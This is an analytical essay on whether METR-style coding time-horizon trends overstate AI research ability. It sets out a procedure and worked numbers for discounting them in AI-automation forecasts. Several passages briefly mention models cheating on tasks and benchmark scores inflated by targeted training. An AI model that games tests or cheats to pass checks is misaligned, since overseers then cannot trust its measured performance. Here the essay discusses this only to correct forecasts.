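One possible reason for the difference is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find the cause of an effect that turns out to be noise, or to use data it isn't allowed to open. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison. If about one in eight delegated tasks were impossible, and METR's curve described the others, OpenAI's 80% horizon would be a third of what it would be without the impossible tasks, while the 50% horizon would fall by less than 30%. That would explain the pattern in the table and leave a gap of roughly tenfold at both success rates.

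OpenAI and METR also measure task length differently. OpenAI's categories refer to how long a task takes a researcher, who presumably knows the project. METR times people who are new to the code, and they can take 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. That difference alone could explain the remaining tenfold gap, even if the model is no worse at OpenAI's tasks than at METR's. But a forecaster who takes a 33-hour horizon to mean 33 hours of an experienced employee's work will still be wrong by a factor of about ten.

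Other differences are harder to quantify. The converted horizons are estimated from an index, not measured by running those models on METR's tasks. People also choose which tasks to delegate, and they may avoid those they expect an agent to fail, which raises its success rate, or give it harder ones as it improves, which hides progress. In an earlier instalment from September, OpenAI described agents handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often.

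Naam's claim about growth matters more to a forecast than the ratio. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If so, the gap is widening and the extrapolated trend overstates growth on real work. But four months is a short period, and the 80% horizon is the figure most affected by impossible tasks. If one task in five were impossible, even a perfect model could only just reach 80% success. The 50% horizon would be a better test of growth.

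Some internal data suggest faster progress outside well-defined work. Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. These are still coding tasks, but a model that could only follow precise instructions would not have improved so much on them. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI is automating some components with people still involved. Google may be behind Anthropic, or the findings may differ because Google's concerns the whole research process and Anthropic's concerns a benchmark index.

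### Proofs of open problems

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. In October 2026, internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic reported that its model had found the core of a faster algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by Lance Fortnow, describes how researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

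A month later, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The theorem shows that quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

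These results show that leaked answers and weak tests can't explain all the progress on verifiable tasks. They also weaken the claim that models can only repeat known methods. Mathematics is one of the easiest areas for companies to use reinforcement learning with verifiers, so the proofs are what one would expect if such training built real skill there. They don't isolate the effect of that training, because larger models and more computation at the time of use may also have contributed.

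Unlike a benchmark score, published proofs also don't show a model's success rate, because nobody publishes a complete list of the conjectures that models tried and failed to prove. This matters more to forecasters than to mathematicians, who need only one correct proof. With a proof checker, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is still a useful mathematician. A model that proposed one good training method in 1,000 would be much less useful, because testing each idea takes an experiment, and some ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one.

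Checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem matters to theorists or is useful to engineers, either. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes two more standard assumptions. The proof came from an internal Anthropic model, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. For one of the problems, the exponent in the running time falls from 2 to 1.9992. Even with a trillion inputs, and ignoring all other overhead, that would save about 2% of the time. Theorists care because they had expected the old exponent to be a barrier, but an engineer would have no reason to use the algorithm.

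Forecasters could still usefully track discoveries over time, since training on a benchmark cannot directly inflate the count. An August 2026 study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush in METR's *Notes* looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. The study came out before the October proofs, and an update would also have to account for effort, because a company that spends ten times as much on famous problems will probably solve more of them with the same model.

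### Whether verifiable work is enough

AI that lacks good research judgement could still greatly speed up AI research if enough of the work consists of improving a measurable quantity. Some of it does, such as making training code faster or lowering a model's error for a given amount of computing. People could continue to choose the questions, as OpenAI describes in its September account. There, agents carry out well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher days, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

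Kwa (2026) ran a two-hour game in which three METR researchers planned two days of their own work as if they had AI agents with a 200-hour time horizon that were "staggeringly good at verifiable tasks and decent at messy tasks". The imagined agents could do about 200 hours of human work overnight, but only on suitable tasks, such as optimising a well-defined metric. Most players guessed that they would get three to five times as much done as with the models of February 2026.

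The game also suggested that implementing ideas quickly can replace some judgement. If agents can build a researcher's top three ideas by the next morning, picking the best one in advance matters less than when the researcher can test only one. This is probably the best argument that verifiable skill may be enough for research, and it applies most strongly to small, quick experiments with a clear result.

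The argument is weaker where experiments are slow. Kwa sketched a future METR project that would take about 42 days, with agents working for only about eight hours. The rest of the time would go to running evaluations, collecting human data, and waiting for reviewers, so faster agents would barely shorten the project. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, thought agents could reduce these delays by predicting what reviewers would say or how an experiment would turn out. But predicting an expert's objections requires some of the research judgement that the argument was supposed to do without.

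The agents' time horizon in the game was about 17 times that of the models METR had in February. If this made people three times as productive, productivity would scale roughly as the horizon to the power of 0.39, and each doubling of the horizon would make researchers about 30% faster. By the same rule, the 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's pilot would correspond to a horizon about 4.5 times as long. This estimate of the scaling comes from guesses in a game, but if it is even roughly right, large gains in time horizons lead to much smaller gains in research productivity.

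AI developers depend on training runs more than METR does, and they have far more computing power. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz says the parts Anthropic redacted include the detailed analysis of bottlenecks.

Cotra's model gives a rough estimate of how much AI could speed up research by automating only verifiable work. A researcher who spends 60% of their time coding would work 2.5 times as fast if AI did all the coding. Overall progress would then be 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, near the bottom of the range that METR considered plausible for Anthropic. For the researcher to work ten times as fast, AI would have to save 90% of their time, including much of the time spent on planning and interpretation, unless researchers changed their methods to rely more on easily produced code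 and less on careful choices.

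## What the trend lines can and cannot show

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks became a major part of training in about 2024. If it has increasingly inflated coding scores since then, the gap between those scores and research skill should have widened. Checking this would require several years of measurements of both, but only coding scores have such a record. Forecasters therefore have to look for signs of inflation in the shape of the coding trend.

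### How fast time horizons have grown

A model's time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives the doubling times in days.

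| Models included | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Growth has been faster in recent years on either suite. But changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, even though the models were mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This effect doesn't appear in the top row because METR reused its old figures for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

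In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days), with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that pace, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of seven months. The old task suite gave a similar doubling time for models since 2024, so the pace seems to have changed little during 2026.

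The horizons themselves are harder to compare across suites. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model. The 27 hours measured in November look close to Cotra's forecast, but the same models might have had longer horizons on the old tasks.

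### Epoch's test for acceleration

A trend can appear to bend because a few models happen to score above the line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this by comparing eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the earliest few data points, used it to predict the later ones, then added the next data point and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months. A curve that bends to fit random variation does badly because its predictions soon go wrong.

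Epoch applied the test to four measures: its own Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best fitted the first three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. For WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best.

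Target-specific training would produce roughly this pattern. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can use reinforcement learning most easily. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a set-up that recent training has not focused on. Epoch warns that progress on tasks that are hard to check may not have sped up either.

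The contrast is weak, however, because WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Suppose an index rises 10 points a year, and individual models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 3 points. With five models spread evenly over one year, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly rise would run from about 3 to 17 points, even if researchers knew the size of the scatter in advance. If the index then rose 15 points a year, researchers could not tell whether it had accelerated. Three years of data with equally frequent releases would narrow the interval to between 8 and 12 points.

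More data on WeirdML V2 would not settle whether models had become better at research tasks such as choosing experiments, because WeirdML V2 is also a coding benchmark graded by a program. A clear difference between it and the other measures would suggest that some coding skills had grown faster than others. But that difference would not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because companies also began training models to reason at length and using much more computation to run them within the same few months.

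### Whether the speed-up is temporary

Early in 2026, some forecasters argued that part of the faster growth could not last. Reinforcement learning had started as a tiny share of training, so companies could expand it quickly at little cost. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a company can spend ten times as much on it by raising the whole budget by 9%. Once it takes 30%, the same tenfold increase requires 3.7 times the budget.

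Suppose that spending on reinforcement learning grows twelvefold a year while total training spending grows fourfold. Reinforcement learning's share of the total then triples each year, from 1% to 3%, 9%, 27% and 81%. The share cannot triple again, so growth in reinforcement learning spending must soon slow to the growth rate of the total. Any extra growth in time horizons that came from the rising share should then disappear.

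On this view, growth would begin to slow in 2026 and return to the seven-month doubling time in 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months would. The result would be a lasting, one-time jump spread over two years, though it is unclear from this argument how much of the jump is broad ability and how much is inflation.

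The predicted slowdown for 2026 has not appeared, at least in METR's estimate of 3.6 months. The prediction for 2027 is still open. Companies do not publish the share of training that goes to reinforcement learning, so that share may have further to grow than the forecasters assumed. Companies may also have expanded reinforcement learning at different times. If Anthropic got its boost about a year after OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suggested, the trend for the best available model could stay steep longer than any one company's trend.

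AI's contribution to research may also have hidden a slowdown. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's study of Anthropic that AI assistance has made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Without that boost, a doubling time of 3.6 months would be about 6.1 months, not far from the original seven. But horizons were already growing quickly in 2024 and 2025, when AI helped researchers much less. For AI assistance to have hidden a slowdown, the benefit from expanding reinforcement learning would have had to fade just as the benefit from AI assistance arrived. The size of the boost surprised Lifland and colleagues, because even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given it less than a 4% chance by November 2026.

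The expansion of reinforcement learning has not produced a sudden leap in time horizons either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably strong arguments that this expansion might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. ryan_greenblatt estimates that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which suggests gradual acceleration, although each yearly figure depends on only a few models.

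### What the statistical checks found

Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. They fitted the curve to some groups of related tasks and tested its predictions on the others. It predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. It made almost no difference for the strongest models.

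Models crossed the flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so easy gains there might explain the faster growth. In METR's January 2026 estimates, an early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 in November 2025. The horizon therefore doubled about every 5.7 months while models were crossing the flat stretch and every 3.7 months after they had left it. If the flat stretch had caused the acceleration, growth should have slowed at that point. (METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March, and a later estimate of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 would make the second doubling time about 3.9 months.)

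Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model also estimates each AI's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$). The acceleration therefore isn't just a result of expressing ability in human time. But the relationship between time and difficulty may change again for tasks longer than 30 hours, the limit of the suite they analysed. The best models' horizons are now close to that limit.

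The human times are another possible source of error. Nathan Witkin objected in Transformer that METR's confidence intervals ignored the uncertainty in these times, which he predicted would be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included it, the intervals for time horizons widened by only 14%. Allowing for people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changed the doubling time. The horizons rose because a task that many people fail is probably harder than the successful attempts suggest.

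Errors that grow with task length could still change the doubling time, and the two critics worry about opposite errors. Witkin argues that specialists might finish METR's long tasks much faster than the people it hired, but could not speed up short tasks as much. METR's times for the long tasks would then be too high, and real growth would be slower than the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too low and real growth faster than the trend. METR would have to release more data to make this testable. In the January suite, METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

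Leaked answers could also distort the trend. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR's original suite took from HCAST, its main collection. Of these, eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks without solutions. The risk of contamination is therefore greater than one might expect given that METR keeps most tasks private. Leaks would make growth look too fast only if newer models had memorised more of the answers than older ones. This is plausible, but Witkin did not test it.

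The choice of success rate matters as well. METR's formula for the 80% horizon is

$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model has a four-hour 50% horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.86, which gives an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. Its successor does better on very long tasks, so the fitted curve becomes flatter. If $h$ rises to five hours and $\beta$ falls to 0.6, the 80% horizon drops to 30 minutes, even if the successor is just as good at short tasks. METR (2026) gives this as a reason not to treat the two horizons as fully independent estimates. A widening gap between them is therefore poor evidence of inflation, and comparisons that rely on 80% horizons, like Naam's, need extra caution.

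A different definition of the horizon can change the growth rate even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The model and the testers both fail more often on longer tasks, so a small improvement in the model can shift the crossing point of their success curves a long way.

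Even with one definition and one set of tasks, past data do not settle which forecast is right. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four reasonable growth curves fitted METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would grow to about 2,700 hours in two years if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, but to about 290 hours if the doubling time immediately returned to seven months.

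### Which kinds of inflation remain possible

Overstating every time horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate, so it cannot have caused the acceleration. The horizons could still be several times too long throughout the record.

A single jump in 2024 is also very unlikely to explain the faster growth alone. After a jump, the line would return to its old slope at a higher level, but horizons kept growing at roughly twice the original pace through 2025 and 2026. A jump could still account for part of the rise, as in Epoch's best fit, where reasoning models started higher and improved faster.

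Growing inflation is the hardest to rule out, because it produces the same steep line as faster growth in ability. If broad ability had kept doubling the horizon every seven months and growing inflation had supplied the rest of the 3.6-month pace, the inflation factor would have had to double about every 7.4 months, growing 6.5-fold between March 2025 and November 2026. That is a large increase, since the entire gap between automated tests and maintainers' decisions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only about sixfold, and much of it may have existed before 2025. If ability had sped up to one doubling every five months, inflation would have needed to grow only threefold, which the coding trend does not rule out.

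Inflation in benchmark scores that grows for a few years and then stops would look the same as growth in real ability until it stopped. If the inflation depended on giving reinforcement learning a larger share of training, it could stop growing when that share reached its limit. But a slowdown in scores would not prove that the earlier gains were inflated, because growth in real ability from the same training would slow too.

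### The missing research record

To distinguish faster growth in ability from growing inflation of benchmark scores, forecasters need several years of results on open-ended research, with the same tasks and grading standards throughout. METR's judgement tasks could provide this once they have a longer record.

OpenAI's internal data come closest to a record of real research, but the published series covers only months. OpenAI measures research output by the lines of code changed, the experiments its researchers run and its own version of the Epoch index. These figures could all rise while the quality of research decisions stayed the same.

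*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index. Giving the same tasks to later models, and having people grade the results without knowing which model produced them, would show whether models improve at this kind of work as quickly as they do on the index.

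Extending such a record to before 2024 would be difficult. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January 2026, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. Models with downloadable parameters can still provide early data points, although they were usually weaker than the best models of their time. A record that starts in 2026 could show whether inflation is growing now, but it would probably take a long time to do so. Even with 228 tasks that a program can grade, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, and a research test would have far fewer tasks and less consistent grades.

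## How much to discount a coding trend in a forecast

A forecaster starting in November 2026 has two numbers for coding, both from Kinniment and colleagues: a time horizon of about 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. There are no equivalent numbers for research skill. Using the coding trend unchanged assumes that research skill grows just as fast, which is as much a guess as any discount. A better approach is to state the assumption as a number and test how much the forecast changes when that number is varied.

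### A procedure

1. Remove leaked and cheated successes. Where possible, close the leak and run the model again, since a model that copied an answer might have solved the task anyway.
2. Find a measure that training did not target, such as real work that people grade without knowing which model did it.
3. Estimate a transfer ratio from coding tasks to that measure, with both gains in doublings of the time horizon.
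4. Decide what the discount applies to. If scores have always been too high by the same factor, lower the whole line. If the factor is growing, flatten the slope. If some of the growth has a temporary cause, let that part end.
5. Run the calculation for the whole range of plausible values, not just the middle one.
6. Change the weights on those values when results arrive on tasks that no company could have trained for.

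Finding an untargeted measure is the hardest part. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out work such as generating and prioritising research ideas. They propose tracking what happens inside companies instead, including how researchers divide their time and how much AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. If AI were getting better at choosing experiments, researchers would probably let it choose more of them, and this would show in their time records, which nobody trains a model to improve. But researchers might also delegate because they are in a hurry, so Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together.

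### Putting a number on what carries over

Let $r$ be the number of doublings in research ability for each doubling of the coding horizon. Nobody has measured $r$, so every value of it below is an assumption.

A transfer ratio from a single training run is not enough to give $r$, because companies also build larger models and use better data, and those gains probably carry over more fully. Suppose that a share $s$ of the growth in coding horizons comes from training aimed at coding tasks, that a fraction $t$ of this part carries over to research, and that the rest carries over completely. Then

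$$r = (1-s) + st$$

The older trend suggests a rough value for $s$. At one doubling every seven months, horizons would grow 51% as fast as they do now, so $s$ is 0.49 if targeted training caused all the extra growth. Then $r$ is 0.51 if none of the extra growth carries over and 0.71 if 40% of it does. Ivison and colleagues found that a little over half of the gain from command-line practice carried over to repairing software. With that fraction, $r$ would be about 0.78, which is probably too high because research is much less like command-line work than software repair is.

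An $r$ of 0.3 requires the more pessimistic assumption that even the older growth in coding horizons overstated the growth in research ability. This could be true if models have always improved faster at engineering than at judgement.

### From 27 hours to a working month

Suppose the forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to do research tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes $\log_2(167/27) = 2.63$ doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is 9.5 months. With a discount on the slope, the wait is

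$$\frac{3.6 \times 2.63}{r} \approx \frac{9.5}{r}\ \text{months}$$

| Assumed $r$ | Research doubling time | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 months | 9.5 months | September 2027 |
| 0.7 | 5.1 months | 13.5 months | January 2028 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 months | 18.9 months | June 2028 |
| 0.3 | 12 months | 31.5 months | July 2029 |

If the forecaster thinks all four values are equally likely, the average wait is about 18 months. Putting the average $r$ of 0.625 into the formula gives only 15 months. The answers differ because the wait depends on $1/r$, so low values of $r$ lengthen the average more than high values shorten it. Lowering $r$ from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 12.6 months, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 saves only 5.4. Calculating the wait from a single best guess for $r$ therefore underestimates the average wait.

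One very pessimistic case can dominate the average. Adding a fifth, equally likely value of 0.1 for $r$ would raise the average wait from 18 months to 34, while the median would be 18.9 months. If $r$ might be zero, the average is infinite. Probabilities by date are more useful. The four values in the table give a 25% chance of reaching the milestone within a year, 50% within 18 months and 75% within two years.

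Uncertainty in the coding trend matters less than uncertainty in $r$. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would move the undiscounted date by 4.3 months in either direction. If the new doubling time is as uncertain, in proportion, as METR's January estimate for models since 2023, the undiscounted wait could be from 7.7 to 11.6 months. The forecast date varies by 22 months across the assumed values of $r$. More precise coding benchmarks would therefore improve this forecast much less than even a rough measurement of research skill.

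### Lower level, flatter slope or temporary boost

The table above assumes that the research horizon is also 27 hours today. It may be shorter. Suppose it is two doublings behind, at just under seven hours, and grows as fast as the coding horizon. Every milestone then arrives 7.2 months later than the coding trend implies, however distant the milestone is.

Two doublings is also an assumption. Using maintainers' decisions instead of automated tests lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon by 2.6 doublings, though some of the rejections were only about style. Naam's 33-fold ratio between benchmark-derived and internal horizons is unlikely to be entirely a real gap in ability, but if it were, it would amount to five doublings, or 18 months.

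Suppose instead that the boost is temporary, and horizons double every 3.6 months for one more year and every seven months after that. The horizon reaches 272 hours before the slowdown begins, so the wait for a working month doesn't change. The wait for a working year, taken here as 2,000 hours, gets nearly ten months longer.

| Assumption | Wait for a working month | Wait for a working year |
|---|---|---|
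| No discount | 9.5 months | 22.4 months |
| Fixed gap of two doublings | 16.7 months | 29.6 months |
| $r = 0.5$ throughout | 18.9 months | 44.7 months |
| Speed-up ends after a year | 9.5 months | 32.1 months |

The fixed gap and the flatter slope give almost the same answer for the nearer milestone, so a forecaster could confuse them there without much harm, but they differ by more than a year for the further one. If the forecaster combines a fixed gap of two doublings with a speed-up that ends after a year, the wait for the working-month milestone is 21.1 months, because the milestone now falls after the speed-up ends.

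### Counting one flaw twice

An $r$ of 0.5 turns a doubling time of 3.6 months into 7.2, which is close to the old pace. A forecaster who chooses 0.5 because the recent speed-up looks like inflation has therefore already removed the speed-up. If the forecaster also expects coding growth to slow after a year but keeps $r$ at 0.5, research ability will then double only every 14 months, and the wait becomes 25.5 months. But if the inflation ends when the speed-up does, $r$ should return to 1 at that point, and the wait is 18.7 months. Keeping $r$ at 0.5 adds about seven months because it discounts the same inflation twice.

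A forecaster who lowers METR's time horizons because models cheat may be correcting for cheating twice, since METR already counts detected cheating as failure.

Forecasters sometimes also build a discount into the milestone by requiring a very long horizon, such as a year, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. Raising the requirement from a month to a year adds 3.6 doublings, or 13 months, to the forecast. Adding a fixed gap for the same untidiness would then count it twice.

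A forecaster can also misread the units. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes newcomers to the code, who can be 5 to 18 times slower than its maintainers. At those ratios, a 167-hour task, about a month of work for a newcomer, takes someone who knows the project 9 to 33 hours. A forecaster who means a month of an experienced employee's work has to add another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, and that adjustment may already cover most of the gap between benchmarks and companies' internal results.

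### Coding that research really needs

Programming is a large part of research, so a forecaster can also discount a coding trend too much by treating all coding ability as irrelevant to research.

Agents can also do badly on tasks that programs can grade. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Programs can grade much of both kinds of work. A forecaster who applied no discount to gradeable work would have been too optimistic about the inference code.

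How much to discount a coding trend depends on what is being forecast. A forecast of how much faster researchers will work needs to discount coding gains only a little, although OpenAI expects that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its figures for code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. In a forecast of when AI will replace researchers, the date depends on the essential ability that AI is slowest to acquire. If $r$ is 1 for building experiments and 0.3 for choosing them, AI could build month-long experiments from September 2027, but people would have to keep choosing them until July 2029.

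### What published forecasts do

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* used two methods to predict a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One method extended METR's trend. The other, called benchmarks-and-gaps, predicted when AI would saturate RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering, and added the time needed to get from there to real-world work. This second method is close to the fixed gap in the example above and makes the gap explicit, but the forecaster has to list the missing abilities in advance, and more may turn up once models have those.

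By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had come to doubt that time horizons were a good basis for the forecast. Its milestone by then was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear what horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite one does. Their preferred measure was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. If the uplift is $U$ today and $U-1$ doubles every $D$ months, it reaches a target $U^*$ after

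$$D \log_2\!\left(\frac{U^*-1}{U-1}\right)\ \text{months}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. That gives 21 months, or May 2028.

An important advantage of uplift over a benchmark score is that uplift falls when a model's code passes tests but takes hours to repair. But uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR trial, while an Anthropic staff survey in April had averaged 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, the wait would be 44 months starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4.

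Lifland and colleagues also tried extrapolating time horizons and company revenue, and found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. The forecasters remained uncertain in their final forecasts, all of which assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

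| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In November the group forecast a later milestone, an AI researcher so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect this to arrive in 2027 unless companies slow down substantially. Lifland and colleagues get July or September 2027 by extending the recent growth in research taste (roughly, skill at choosing what to try), and mid-2028 by extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up. Their full model gives February 2027, based on their estimate that AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast.

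None of these calculations extends a coding benchmark and assumes that research follows. Forecasting research taste separately is a sensible way to deal with the gap, provided that someone can measure taste. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on verifiable tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than experts. These results suggest that some research judgement can be graded, but they are weaker evidence about judgement on questions that no existing benchmark can settle.

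METR's assessment of Anthropic had the largest influence on the November forecasts, and Anthropic removed the assessment's most informative evidence before publication. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, also moved strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he argues that research labour at Anthropic grew far more than one would expect from about two years' progress on a capabilities index. If so, the index understated the growth in useful research work, whereas a discount corrects for overstatement. In the terms used here, $r$ would have been above 1.

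Davidson's confidence depends on METR's assessment being right. Davidson's first version, posted on 12 November, said without qualification that AI was "already much better at AI research than I had realized". The revised version, posted six days later, said this was true if METR's report was taken at face value. Davidson also made only a moderate update towards an intelligence explosion, in which automated research keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A shortage of computing for experiments could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace.

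Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorses METR's findings but thinks forecasters have changed their minds too quickly. The argument is based on what researchers would give up to keep their AI. If AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

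The calculation treats one researcher working seven times as fast as equal to 49 researchers at normal speed, because adding people to a team brings diminishing returns. Losing 40% of a team leaves 60%, so the AI has to make up a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67, in headcount. The square root of that gives a speed-up of about 1.3. This figure measures the gain over GPT-5.2, so the total speed-up over working without AI must be larger. The comparison is still useful because the dispute is about how much faster research has become since late 2025. The figure also comes from a different company than the one METR studied.

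Tadepalli offers another possible explanation for part of Anthropic's faster progress: its compute for experiments may have grown faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but didn't rule this out. If compute for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would also have good reason to buy more compute for experiments.

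In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject the idea that coding progress leads directly to fast progress everywhere. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A growing gap means an $r$ below 1, so if they are right, a forecast should not discount the coding trend by a fixed gap. They also expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, which would add a delay that $r$ does not include. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor was not surprised that models did badly on METR's open-ended tasks, but he told MIT Technology Review that much more work is needed.

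### Forecasts that were too cautious

Sceptical adjustments have often made forecasts worse. When the best model's horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, extending the 2019–2025 trend would have given 16 hours, the trend since 2024 43 hours, and the pace of 2025 alone 54 hours. Cotra mostly relied on the 2019–2025 trend, the slowest of the three, and adjusted it upwards a little. She later concluded that the previous year would have been a better guide than the previous seven.

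The forecast looked far too low within weeks, when Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. But METR's November figure was 27 hours, which is much closer to the original forecast than to the revised one, though it was measured on different tasks. The original forecast is therefore a less clear example of excessive caution than it seemed in March.

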